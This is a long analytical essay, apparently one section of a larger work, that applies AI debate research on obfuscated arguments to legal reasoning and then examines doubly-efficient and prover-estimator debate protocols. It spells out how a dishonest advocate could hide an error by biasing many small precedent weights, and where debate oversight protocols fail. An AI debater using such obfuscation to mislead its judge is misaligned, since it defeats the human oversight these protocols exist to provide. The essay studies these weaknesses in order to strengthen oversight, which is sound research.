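In December 2023 the Bolivian tribunal applied the opinion and set aside its own 2017 ruling. El País' *El Tribunal Constitucional establece que la reelección indefinida no existe* (2023) notes that the judges of the 2017 ruling belonged to an earlier term, so the tribunal had new members. According to Centroamérica360, the 2023 judges wrote that limiting re-election was a suitable way to keep one person from holding on to power. Morales called the decision political. ALnavío's *Tribunal de Bolivia impide reelección indefinida y saca de contienda a Morales* reports that the decision allowed presidents only two terms, consecutive or not. The constitution's text is less strict, since it mentions only consecutive re-election. The correction therefore added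 another disputable step.

The correction took six years, and Morales ran in 2019 before it was complete. But the main argument had only about five steps, and a critic could examine each one. Critics disagreed about which step was worst, and more than one step may have been wrong.

### Rejecting an argument for where it leads

Abinger in 1842 and Rehnquist in 1995 each rejected an argument because accepting it would mean accepting too much else. This kind of objection is useful to an advocate who can't find the faulty step. But it works only if the argument does lead to those further conclusions and they are wrong.

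Alderson was too pessimistic about the first condition. He could see no stopping place between one step beyond the contract and fifty, but Cardozo later proposed one. Under Cardozo's rule, the manufacturer had to know of a probable danger, not just a possible one, though he left open whether a company that made only a part would be liable. The second condition is a problem for Abinger, because many legal systems now allow the claims by injured passengers that alarmed him. Rehnquist had a better starting point, because even the dissenters agreed that Congress could not have unlimited power.

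Barnes's argument from perpetual motion is even stronger, because no competent physicist would accept a machine that runs forever without energy. But an adjudicator who treats an unwelcome consequence as impossible can use the same form of argument to reject a sound legal claim.

### Why corrections come late

The delay before a court overrules a decision is a poor measure of how hard the mistake was to find. On the day of the judgment, Bartlett named the step he rejected, and Inarra Zeballos criticised the Bolivian tribunal's reading of the Convention within nine months. Courts may leave a known mistake alone because later decisions and people's plans depend on it. Thomas acknowledged that, for this reason, it might be impossible to overturn sixty years of decisions on commerce. In Bolivia, the reversal followed an outside court's opinion and a change of judges.

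Overruling also shows only that later judges disagreed with earlier ones. Someone who thinks *Lopez* corrected an error may think *Raich* brought it back, while someone who agrees with Breyer will think *Raich* was the correction.

These histories show that lawyers can reject the result of a long argument while disagreeing about where it failed, but not how often this happens. All three are famous partly because people fought over them, so they are more likely than other lines of cases to involve disagreement about the faulty step. A mistake that no lawyer has suspected would not appear in a list of famous cases. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to choose lines of cases without knowing how they turned out, and ask lawyers to mark the weakest step in each without seeing one another's answers.

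## Could a dishonest advocate build the same trap from legal materials?

Barnes and Christiano wrote their obfuscated physics arguments on purpose, and a dishonest lawyer could try to do the same with a constitution. Suppose a constitution says, "Emergency powers lapse after ninety days unless the Assembly renews them." After a flood, the president declares an emergency and takes over a hotel to house people who lost their homes. The Assembly meets as usual but never votes on the emergency. A year later the president still has the hotel, and its owner sues. Nobody disputes these facts. The president's advocate believes the powers ended after ninety days but has to argue that they are still lawful.

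### Ten steps to a year without a vote

| Step | Rests on | Could an opponent refute it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clause sets out no procedure for renewal. | Text | No, it is true. |
| 2. A court once held that the Assembly had approved a treaty by staying silent. | Precedent | No, it is true. |
| 3. The Assembly can therefore renew emergency powers by staying silent. | Precedent | Yes. Under the treaty clause, silence counts as approval. The emergency clause has no such rule. |
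| 4. The Assembly may vote to end an emergency at any time. | Structure | No, another clause allows this. |
| 5. If it doesn't, its members must want the emergency to continue. | Structure | Yes. They may be deadlocked, or afraid to vote. |
| 6. The purpose of the ninety-day limit is to keep the Assembly in control. | Purpose | No, this is a reasonable account. |
| 7. A silent Assembly is still in control, because it could always vote. | Purpose | Yes. If that were enough, the drafters had no reason to add a limit. |
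| 8. Silence on the ninetieth day therefore counts as renewal. | Steps 3, 5 and 7 | Yes. The powers would then never lapse. |
| 9. Each renewal lasts another ninety days. | Text | Probably not. |
| 10. The Assembly was silent on days 90, 180, 270 and 360, so the powers are still lawful after a year. | Steps 8 and 9 | Only by refuting step 8. |

This is a bad trap because the owner's advocate can refute four of the steps, most easily step 8. If silence counts as renewal, the powers end only when the Assembly votes to end them. But the Assembly could already do that under step 4, so the ninety-day clause would have no effect. A judge could follow this in a minute, and the debate would end after one round.

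### What the advocate knows and leaves out

The president's advocate has presumably read the treaty clause and chosen not to mention it. Step 3 therefore contains a concealed error, which is a much easier problem than an obfuscated argument. An opponent can find the error by reading the same materials. The opponent can also expose it in cross-examination by asking, "What does silence mean under the treaty clause?", because the advocate knows the answer and has to give it or lie. Professional rules in the United States also require a lawyer to tell the court about a controlling decision that directly contradicts the client's case if the other side has missed it.

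One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that the advocate reveals everything it knows. If the mistake comes out, it was a concealed error. In an obfuscated argument, the advocate does not know which step is wrong, so a duty to disclose would not expose the mistake.

### Replacing the weak steps

To build a better trap, the president's advocate needs steps that neither side can settle without a lot of work, so the advocate needs rulings about clauses with similar words. If the advocate cited only rulings that let a public body act after a missed deadline, the owner's advocate could reply that many deadlines come with no stated penalty, while under this clause the powers lapse. Suppose there are 400 rulings on similar clauses, about permits, offices and powers that "lapse" or "expire" after a certain time. In some, the courts held that the power ended automatically, and in others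 they let it continue until someone put the matter right.

The advocate can now replace the steps that failed:

- **Steps 2 and 3:** Taken together, the 400 rulings support letting a power continue when ending it suddenly would harm people who depend on it.
- **Step 5:** Taken together, the constitution's other clauses favour keeping the government running when the Assembly fails to act.
- **Step 7:** Housing flood victims does more for the purposes of emergency powers than an automatic ending would.
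- **Step 8:** The powers therefore continued after the ninetieth day, although the Assembly should have voted.

The last two steps need only small changes. The owner's advocate still thinks the conclusion is wrong, but it is harder for her to decide where the argument fails. The 400 rulings may not support what the president's advocate claims, or they may support it but a rule for fishing permits may not extend to a president's emergency powers. If she thinks these are about equally likely, she is in the position that Barnes and Christiano's recipe is meant to produce.

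The main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each ruling, and a dishonest advocate can spread an error thinly across those weights, as in the debate about counting primes. The number of rulings is a smaller problem. If each is 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 267 hours, but a language model could read them all quickly.

Suppose, artificially, that lawyers score each of 400 rulings from −1 (strong support for an automatic ending) to +1 (strong support for letting the power continue), and that perfectly fair scores would add up to −10. If the dishonest advocate scores every ruling 0.05 too high, the total rises by 20, to +10. An opponent who corrects the bias in one ruling changes the total by only 0.05, which is too little to affect the result. A neutral reader could look for the bias by scoring a random sample. But if that reader's own scores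 are typically off by about 0.3 in either direction, the average for 40 rulings is still uncertain by about 0.05, which is as large as the bias. Scoring all 400 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.015, but the reader would then be doing almost the whole job to catch the advocate.

### How much of the trap carries over

Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments gives six conditions, and the improved argument meets some of them better than others.

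The trap works only if a few flaws are enough to make the argument fail, which depends on how the advocate arranges the steps. If precedent, structure and purpose each support step 8 separately, the argument is convergent and one mistake may not matter. The advocate could make it conjunctive by claiming that the rulings apply only because structure and purpose also favour continuity, but a judge who adds up small doubts would then trust it less.

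The argument also has to be too long to check. A human judge can check ten steps, but may not be able to check the 400 rulings behind one of them. An AI adjudicator could check every quotation and every claim about what a court held, but to weigh the rulings it would have to adopt some view of how much each one matters.

The condition that neither debater knows where the flaw is applies less well to law than to physics. In the physics debates, the two sides nearly agreed about each small claim. Lawyers often disagree openly about many steps, and each may confidently name a different one as the mistake, as the justices did in the case about guns near schools. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post makes a similar point about political arguments, writing that people with opposing worldviews will never get as far as agreeing on each step because each side has assumptions that justify dismissing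 the other's evidence. The judge of such a dispute hears many suggestions about where the mistake is but has no easy way to choose among them.

Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have to argue for a belief differently from how she reached it, because the judge does not share her intuitions. The owner's advocate may see at once that the powers have lapsed. But if the judge takes the 400 rulings seriously, the advocate has to weigh them too, and her argument will be as long and as easy to doubt as a dishonest one.

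She may also be unable to show that someone would have found a mistake in her own argument. Barnes and Christiano note that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Opposing lawyers may have had a century to attack the rulings she relies on, but a mistaken ruling can survive because people have come to depend on it. Judges have no agreed test for when this reliance should protect a mistake. Fallon, in *Arguing in Good Faith about the Constitution*, writes that he knows of no plausible, rule-like formula for when courts should overrule constitutional precedents that were wrong from the start.

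The remaining condition is that both debaters have an independent way to know that the conclusion is wrong. Legal arguments differ most from one another on this condition.

### When the words settle the question

In the hotel case, the text offers a way to check the conclusion without relying on the 400 rulings. A year is longer than ninety days, and everyone agrees that the Assembly never voted. Even if the owner's advocate cannot follow the rulings, she can be sure that the president's advocate is wrong. This resembles the argument from perpetual motion, except that a judge with no legal training can follow it as easily as she can.

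The dishonest advocate's best response is to stop defending the ten steps and attack the text's apparent clarity. Bradley and Siegel (2015), in *Constructed Constraint and the Constitutional Text*, explain why this can work. They agree with textualists that clear text limits what American lawyers can argue, but they find that whether lawyers see a text as clear depends partly on purpose, structure, consequences, past practice and precedent, which lawyers supposedly consider only when a text is unclear.

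Suppose the flood in the hotel case had also destroyed the Assembly's building and killed so many members that it could not legally meet. The clause would be the same, but far fewer people would be certain that the president had to empty the hotel on day 91. The text seemed clear in the original case partly because readers knew that the Assembly could have voted.

American law has real examples. The First Amendment begins with the word "Congress", but courts apply it to other parts of the government too. In 1861 President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, without waiting for Congress, although the clause about suspension is in the part of the Constitution about Congress. Bradley and Siegel use both as case studies. They also mention *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court found a statute's definition of "chemical weapon"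 ambiguous partly because of the serious consequences of reading it literally.

A literal reading that everyone rejects can show how much readers rely on assumptions the text doesn't state. The US Constitution requires the president to be a "natural born" citizen. Fallon observes that, taken literally, this might exclude anyone born by caesarean section. Nobody reads it that way, because everyone assumes the drafters had a different concern.

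According to Bradley and Siegel, a text controls the result when people see it as clear, as applying to the situation, and as covering everything relevant to the question. An advocate can dispute any of these conditions. The president's advocate might argue that "renews" is unclear, that the president took the hotel under an ordinary disaster law rather than emergency powers, or that another clause requires the president to protect life in all circumstances. None of these arguments is very good in the hotel case, but each can draw the owner's advocate into another long dispute. Even a plain text therefore protects her only if the judge refuses to treat every doubt about it as serious.

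Barnes and Christiano could keep disputes like this out of their physics debates. When debaters disagreed about what a puzzle meant, they could ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate and whose answers about the wording were final. Courts have no equivalent, because they often have to decide what the wording means.

In a contested case, there may be no independent way to check the answer. Suppose that on day 80 the Assembly passed a budget that paid for the flood shelters until the end of the year. Did it renew the emergency powers? The president's advocate can say that an Assembly that pays for an emergency has agreed to it, and the owner's advocate can reply that paying for shelters is different from letting the president seize a hotel. Neither can settle the matter by counting days. Whether either argument contains a mistake depends on a long dispute in legal philosophy.

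### A right answer that nobody can prove

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argued that even hard cases usually have right answers. His example is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later refuses to honour it. The community is divided about whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious, and very few of the legislators thought about the question. Many lawyers would conclude that the statute does not settle it. Dworkin replied that people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as historians do about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower.

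The obvious objection is that the status of a Sunday contract, unlike Richard's guilt, does not depend on physical events. Dworkin thought this objection relied on the idea that a legal claim can be true only if someone could prove it to any rational person who knew all the physical facts and everything people did and thought. He used a game about Charles Dickens's novel *David Copperfield* to argue against that idea.

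In the strict form of the game, players may say something about David only if Dickens wrote it or it follows from what he wrote, so most questions about David have no answer. In a looser form, players may also say whatever best explains what Dickens wrote. Most interesting questions then have answers, and players can give each other reasons, although nobody can prove an answer to a player who disagrees. A few questions, such as David's blood type, still have no answer, because no blood type would explain the story better than another.

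Dworkin thought law was like the looser game. He held that a legal claim is true if it follows from the best justification of the law that everyone accepts as settled. The justification has to fit that law, and if two fit equally well, the better one is the one that is better as a matter of political morality. He expected ties to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a modern legal system with much settled law.

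On this view, one of the two advocates in the budget case is wrong, and that advocate's argument contains an error even if no lawyer can demonstrate it. The strict game would give no answer, because the constitution's drafters never mentioned budgets. But there is probably settled law on how the Assembly consents to other matters and on when the government may take property, and one reading of "renews" would fit that law better.

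The error might take a lot of work to find. In *Natural Law Revisited* (1982), Dworkin conceded that no actual judge could work out a full justification of all the law, so he imagined one who could: Hercules, "a lawyer of superhuman skill, learning, patience and acumen". Fortson writes in *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?* that Hercules has every relevant past case at his disposal. An AI system could come close to that. But Hercules also has to compare political theories, and Dworkin accepted that lawyers with different moral views would compare them differently. A human judge who consulted such a system could check the cases it cited more easily than the political theory behind them.

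This hidden error differs from the one in Barnes's water puzzle because Barnes knew that the puzzle's conclusion was wrong. In the budget case, each advocate may sincerely believe that the other is wrong, and only Hercules could be sure who is right.

Others think that cases without answers are common. Dorf (2003) writes in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design* that legal and constitutional rules frequently fail to produce a definite answer to a concrete dispute. Dworkin pointed out that searching the law reports would not resolve this disagreement, because every published opinion argues that one side has the better case. For the same reason, a researcher could not measure how often legal arguments contain hidden errors just by counting the cases where judges admitted they could not find an answer.

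### When the rules run out

H.L.A. Hart (1977), in *American Jurisprudence Through English Eyes*, described two exaggerated pictures of what judges do. In the Noble Dream, the law always has an answer and judges only have to find it. In the Nightmare, judges always make up the law while pretending to find it. According to *E-Mail to Rebecca*, a review of a biography of Hart, he found both pictures equally inadequate. Hart thought judges sometimes find the law and sometimes make it.

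In Hart's account, a general rule has a core of clear cases and an edge where it no longer settles what to do. A judge at the edge can still give good reasons, but has to make a choice that the rule left open. The original hotel case is in the core of the ninety-day clause, but the case with the budget could well be at its edge. If so, neither advocate's argument contains a hidden mistake about whether the Assembly renewed the powers, because there is no fact to be mistaken about.

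Barnes and Christiano's formal example uses two claims, A and "if A, then F", and works only if A is either true or false. Let A be "taken together, past rulings treat a vote to fund something as consent to it", and let F be "the president's powers are still lawful". If the rulings leave A open, A is neither true nor false, and neither is the claim that A leads to F. The owner's advocate may be able to show that her opponent hasn't established either claim, but she can't show that either is false. The result then depends on who had the burden of proof, which Lawson's default rules are meant to settle.

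It also means that both advocates can be dishonest. The president's advocate tells the judge that the law already allows the powers to continue, and the owner's advocate says that the law already ended them. If both believe that the law leaves the question open, both are defending an answer they think is wrong, whereas an honest debater would say that the judge has to choose.

Sometimes the legal answer is that the judge has a choice. Dworkin gives the example of a statute that sets a sentence of three to five years and leaves the exact length to the judge. He distinguishes such cases from those where critics say the judge has a choice only because the law doesn't settle the question. An advocate could prove that the sentencing statute grants a choice by pointing to its words, but it's much harder to prove that hundreds of rulings, taken together, don't settle a question.

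Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with unclear limits. "Renews" could be ambiguous between a formal vote and any act of support, while "emergency" is vague, since nobody can say exactly when a flood stops being one. They add that leaving a term open can help people with different aims cooperate. The drafters of the ninety-day clause may have chosen "renews" because they could not agree on what should count. If so, there is no true meaning to find, because the drafters deliberately left it out.

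More computing power would not help with that search. If an AI adjudicator picked a reading anyway, that would be ambiguity collapse. Courts also choose between readings, but as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, people can usually see who made an institution's decision and how, and can contest it.

A judge watching the debate may be unable to tell whether there is a hidden error or no error because the law doesn't settle the issue. In both cases, each advocate has a respectable argument that the other can't refute. More research might find a hidden error, but if the law doesn't settle the issue, the useful question is who should decide it.

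### A mistake that could be in several places

Fallon, who taught constitutional law at Harvard, offers a third account. He thinks lawyers who argue in good faith compare their general methods with their views about particular cases, and revise one or the other until the two agree. Philosophers call this a search for reflective equilibrium. In his account, judges usually change their view of a case to suit methods they have already accepted, but they may also revise a method because of a new case.

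Consider a judge in the original hotel case who starts out believing four things:

- A court should follow clear text.
- The ninety-day clause is clear.
- The 400 rulings apply to the clause.
- Those rulings let the president's powers continue.

If the first two are right, the powers have ended, but if the last two are right, they have not. The judge therefore has to give up at least one of the four, and giving up any one would remove the contradiction.

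Fallon's earlier theory, from 1987, suggests which one to give up. As Law & Liberty's *Is Libertarianism the Law?* explains, judges first try to make five kinds of argument agree: text, the drafters' intent, constitutional theory, precedent and values. If they can't, they follow a loose ranking, with text at the top and values at the bottom. Since text outranks precedent, the judge should conclude that the 400 rulings do not govern this clause. But the ranking helps only if the judge still thinks the clause is clear, and a clever advocate will attack that belief.

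In Fallon's account, which step counts as the mistake depends partly on how the judge chooses to resolve the conflict, whereas in formal logic a false claim is false whatever anyone does about it. One judge may limit the 400 rulings to permits and minor offices. Another may decide that "lapse" was never as clear as it looked. Both may be acting in good faith, but they will name different steps as the mistake. An honest debater who has to pick a single false subclaim may therefore lose before a judge who would resolve the conflict differently, even though that judge agrees that something in the argument is wrong.

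The judge may also have to choose between different kinds of meaning. Fallon lists several that the Supreme Court has relied on, including the literal meaning of the words, the meaning their authors intended, a meaning that is reasonable given the provision's purpose, and the meaning earlier decisions have given it. In the budget case, "renews" might require a formal vote in one sense and not in another. Cross-examination could make the president's advocate choose one sense and keep to it, but the judge would still have to decide which sense should control.

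Law & Liberty objects that the theory's five kinds of argument are so open-ended that people with opposite views can use them to reach opposite results. If so, a dishonest advocate could offer the judge a set of beliefs that fit together as well as the honest advocate's do. LeDuc (2018), in *Book Review*, thinks Fallon wrongly puts theory before practice. A judge who agreed with LeDuc might start by rejecting the year without a vote, and never decide which general belief to revise.

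Fallon admits that many people think arguments about constitutional method are largely a sham. He disagrees, partly because he prefers to interpret his colleagues charitably. That charity makes less sense for an AI system trained to win debates. A better safeguard is his requirement that judges apply their premises with reasonable consistency across cases. In a 2014 case about presidential appointments, for example, Justice Breyer accepted that a clear original meaning would settle the question if no precedent were directly on point, and Fallon expects him to hold to that in later cases. The owner's advocate could likewise ask whether the president's advocate would let a hostile president keep emergency powers based on the same 400 rulings.

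### Attacking the conclusion directly

An experienced lawyer might object that this matters little in court, because advocates can attack the conclusion without finding the false step. The owner's advocate can say that a clause ending emergency powers after ninety days cannot allow them to continue for a year, whatever the 400 rulings imply together. Rehnquist did something similar in the case about guns near schools. Courts don't have to make advocates choose one subclaim, as a strict recursive debate does.

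The dishonest side can attack its opponent's conclusion too. The president's advocate can say that no sensible constitution would force the government to put flood victims out on the street because the Assembly was slow, whatever the owner's argument from the text seems to show. Each side now claims to know that the other's argument contains a mistake somewhere, as in the debate about RSA-2048.

In the hotel case, the judge can break the symmetry by asking each side for an example. The judge could ask the owner's advocate whether the government had any lawful way to keep the flood victims housed after ninety days. It did, because the Assembly could have voted to renew the powers, so her reading does not lead to the disaster that the president's advocate describes. The judge could also ask the president's advocate for a case in which the powers would lapse on day 90 under his reading. He has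 no answer on the original ten steps, but with the 400 rulings he can say that the powers lapse when nobody depends on them. Almost every emergency measure has someone who depends on it, however, and a president could make sure that someone does.

Asking the same questions helps much less in the budget case. If the owner is right, the president may lose the power to run shelters that the Assembly has just voted to pay for. If the president is right, members who vote for blankets and food may also have unknowingly let the president keep someone's hotel. A reasonable constitution might produce either result, so the judge cannot rule out a reading from its result alone.

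## Would newer debate protocols help with legal arguments?

In a recursive debate about the hotel, the owner's advocate has to name the false subclaim in the president's argument. If she can't find it, she may lose even though she knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers have since designed rules that require less of the honest side. Doubly-efficient debate makes the other side write out every step, including any false one. Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without naming the false one.

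### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from the problem of training a model to draft laws and contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so someone has to be sure of every passage, but experts can't read every draft. In the simplest version of their protocol:

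1. One debater writes out the entire argument in steps that the judge could decide.
2. The other debater reads it and points to one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, the debater who wrote the argument wins.

An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the debaters have already broken the whole argument into steps simple enough for the judge, so a capable opponent who reads all of them will recognise a false one. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge makes a fixed number of judgments however long the argument is, and the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

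A judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read. If a circuit of *s* simple logical operations can answer the question, log(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million operations. That figure leaves out the debaters' work, which would be large for a long legal argument.

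The president's argument relies on 400 rulings of about 10,000 words each, or about four million words in total. If explaining what each ruling supports takes 50 small steps, his advocate has to write 20,000 steps. If the advocate also has to show that he weighed the rulings consistently by comparing every pair, he needs another 79,800 comparisons. One language model could write all this and another could read it, so this much work might be acceptable for a constitutional case, but probably not for a minor case such as a parking fine.

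Lawyers may not know how to write some of the steps, which is a harder problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may learn shortcuts in training that a person could check only in a much longer form. If the longer form grows with the square of the number of steps the model takes, 10,000 steps become 100 million. A lawyer's sense of how much weight a ruling deserves may depend on years of reading, and a full justification would have to include much of that reading. The advocate could instead write "this ruling deserves little weight" as a single step, but the judge would then need the lawyer's sense of weight to decide whether that step is right.

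People also give inconsistent answers to questions like that. The 2023 protocol accounts for this by having the writer state how likely a judge is to accept each step. If the opponent disputes a number, the judge has to answer the same question repeatedly to find the true rate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants, which require about 20 million independent answers even when the result is least sensitive to errors in the steps. The constants in proofs of this kind are seldom meant to be practical, but a fixed number of judgments can still be very large.

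Writing the short version and expanding only the disputed step would save work, but the opponent would have to know which step to dispute, which makes obfuscation possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether the writer can really solve problems of the kind the argument depends on. For RSA-2048, the opponent could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the writer which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, it probably couldn't check the original intervals either. This test works only if the copy can't tell the planted problem from a real one, and one of the post's authors conceded in a comment that they didn't know how to complete the protocol. In the legal case, the owner's advocate could invent 400 rulings with a balance she had fixed in advance, but she would find it hard to make them as untidy as real ones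 and still be sure of the answer.

### Giving probabilities instead of picking a step

In prover-estimator debate, the prover gives an answer and supports it with subclaims, and the estimator says how likely they are to be true. The two first agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true". In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate then goes like this:

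1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a small starting payment if the draw matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's number for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and offers subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
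4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the agreed rule turns the marks into a result for the claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier number in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's number for it carries over.
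6. In the last round the judge decides the remaining claim, and the prover wins or loses the difference between that decision and the estimator's number.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's decision counts most.

Suppose the president's advocate is the prover. He claims the powers are still lawful because the 400 rulings let a power continue and because their rule covers emergency powers. The owner's advocate is sure from the text that he is wrong, so she gives his conclusion a probability of zero. Because she doesn't know which subclaim is false, she says there is a 50% chance that only the claim about the rulings is false and a 50% chance that only the claim about emergency powers is.

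Each subclaim now has a 50% chance of being true, but there is no chance that both are. Her probabilities are consistent with the zero she gave the conclusion, so he can't exploit an inconsistency. If she could only give each subclaim its own probability, someone might multiply them and conclude that she thought his argument had a 25% chance of being right.

### A 64-step trap

If the president's advocate splits each claim in half for six rounds, he has 64 steps. Suppose exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The owner's advocate can say that each step has a 63/64 chance of being true, or about 98.4%. The president's advocate then has to pick a step and say whether her probability is too high or too low.

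If he says her number is too low, the judge finds the step true 63 times out of 64, and he gains 1/64 each time. The other time he loses 63/64. His average gain is (63/64 × 1/64) − (1/64 × 63/64), which is zero. He also gains nothing on average by saying it is too high. He gets no starting reward either, because she gave his conclusion a probability of zero.

An honest prover with a sound 64-step argument does only slightly better. Against an honest estimator, who gives every claim 100%, the prover earns just the starting payment of 1/128. A dishonest estimator could say that the conclusion is false and give each step 63/64, as the owner's advocate did. The honest prover would then say that the number was too low, be right every time, and gain 1/64. That is the whole difference in payoff between a sound argument and an obfuscated one, and it is small because the last round can be worth up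 to 1.

The owner's advocate could easily choose numbers because the flaw was equally likely to be anywhere. For harder cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator of limited size can produce good numbers. They imagine one that starts with even guesses and corrects them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, they note, because each correction requires the right answers, so training would have to find a suitable estimator.

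### Stability and the two guarantees

An honest prover's reward depends on stability. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let *M* be the agreed rule for combining them. Now imagine a random process that changes some of the answers, producing a new list *z′* in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε:

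if P(*z′ᵢ* ≠ *zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every subclaim *i*, then P(*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

This has to hold for every ε and every claim the debate might reach. The number ρ limits how fast errors can grow from one level of the argument to the next.

The condition concerns each subclaim's probability on its own. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

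For an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- **Completeness:** An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. The argument has to be ρ-stable, and the prover has to know the right answer to every subclaim. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.
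- **Soundness:** For every prover there is an estimator of limited size who keeps the prover's average payment to at most *c*/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here *c* is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a small error. The argument doesn't have to be stable.

Splitting the 64 steps in half at every level gives ρ = 2 and *d* = 6, so the honest prover's guaranteed payment is 1/2⁷, or 1/128. A prover who is right on 90% of such questions is guaranteed at most 0.9/128 + η, which is slightly less.

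The role of the owner's advocate therefore matters. As the estimator, she doesn't need to find the flaw or have a stable argument of her own. As the prover, she needs both a stable argument and answers, but she can ignore the 400 rulings. She can say that the clause sets a limit of ninety days, that a year has passed and that the Assembly never voted. If the judge can decide those three claims directly, then ρ = 3 and *d* = 1, and her guaranteed payment is 1/9. A short conjunctive argument like this is not a serious problem for her, but if the president's advocate persuades the judge that the text is unclear, she may need a much longer one to defend it.

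The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions. That suits training, where the aim is to reward honesty in general, but the hotel owner has only one case. The theory also assumes that every subclaim has a right answer, but nobody can know the answer to a legal question that the law leaves open.

Another assumption is that the debaters know the same things. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol online, and a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantees need the estimator to know what the prover knows, and that a stronger or very different model could make arguments its opponent couldn't handle. Two copies of one model should be fairly evenly matched, but AI advocates hired separately by the government and a hotel owner may not be.

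### Are legal arguments stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability with small, constant values of ρ wherever people settle the truth by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence. They give empirical science and legal arguments as examples, but work out only a scientific one. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim is overturned only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, are wrong. If a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change. The conclusion's risk is four times each supporting study's, so ρ = 4.

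In a conjunctive argument, by contrast, every step is necessary. If there are *q* true steps and at most one goes wrong at a time, each with probability ε, the conclusion fails with probability *q*ε. This is the worst case, because the chance that at least one step is wrong never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. So ρ = *q*. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) get the same result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, using a computer science measure equivalent to stability.

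The city's case against the scooter rider rested on a precedent, another section of the ordinance and the purpose of the ban. If all three of its supports are true, ρ depends on how many the city needs:

| What the city needs | ρ |
|---|---|
| All three supports | 3 |
| Any two | 1.5 |
| Any one | 1 |

To be useful for legal arguments, the protocol needs ρ to be much smaller than the number of subclaims, and in a long interpretive chain it isn't. In the drug example, ρ is about 4 for 99 studies, so a few checks can replace many. Splitting a conjunction in half gives a lower ρ of 2, but each split has only two subclaims, so ρ is as high as it can be.

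Claims about what courts generally do are more promising, but they can be unstable when the courts are closely divided. Suppose the president needs more than half of the 400 rulings to support him. If 267 do, he loses his majority only if 67 of them are wrong, so ρ is about 4. If 210 support him, ten mistakes are enough and ρ is 21. If only 201 support him, a single mistake is enough and ρ is 201, as in a conjunction of 201 steps. People are more likely to dispute evenly balanced questions, so legal arguments may be least stable in the cases where a judge most needs help.

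Courts rarely count precedents like votes. One decision of the highest court can outweigh hundreds from lower courts. The protocol can handle this if the debaters agree on the rule in advance, but lawyers often disagree about the rule. The city and the rider might accept all three supports and still argue about whether the city needs all of them or only two.

### What a long conjunction costs

With a guaranteed payment as small as 1/128, a single debate says little about whether the prover is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. The table compares three arguments of similar size, ignoring constant factors:

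| Argument | Claims at the bottom | Guaranteed payment | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps necessary, split in halves | 64 | 1/128 | 64 |
| All steps necessary, split in threes | 81 | 1/243 | 81 |
| Any two of each three subclaims enough | 81 | about 1/8 | about 5 |

For the conjunctions, the protocol needs as many debates as there are steps, so it saves nothing over checking every step. The argument with spare support needs about five debates instead of 81.

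The estimator's work also grows as the payment shrinks. To guarantee that the prover is right more than 95% of the time on the 64-step questions, the proof sets η at 1/12,800. The limit on the estimator's size contains 1/η², which is then about 164 million. It also contains 2^(3q), because the estimator has to cover every combination of *q* subclaims. This is 64 for two subclaims, but it has 90 digits for 99 drug studies. These are upper limits from a proof, and training might produce a much smaller estimator, but they rule out any guarantee for a single round that contains a large body of precedent.

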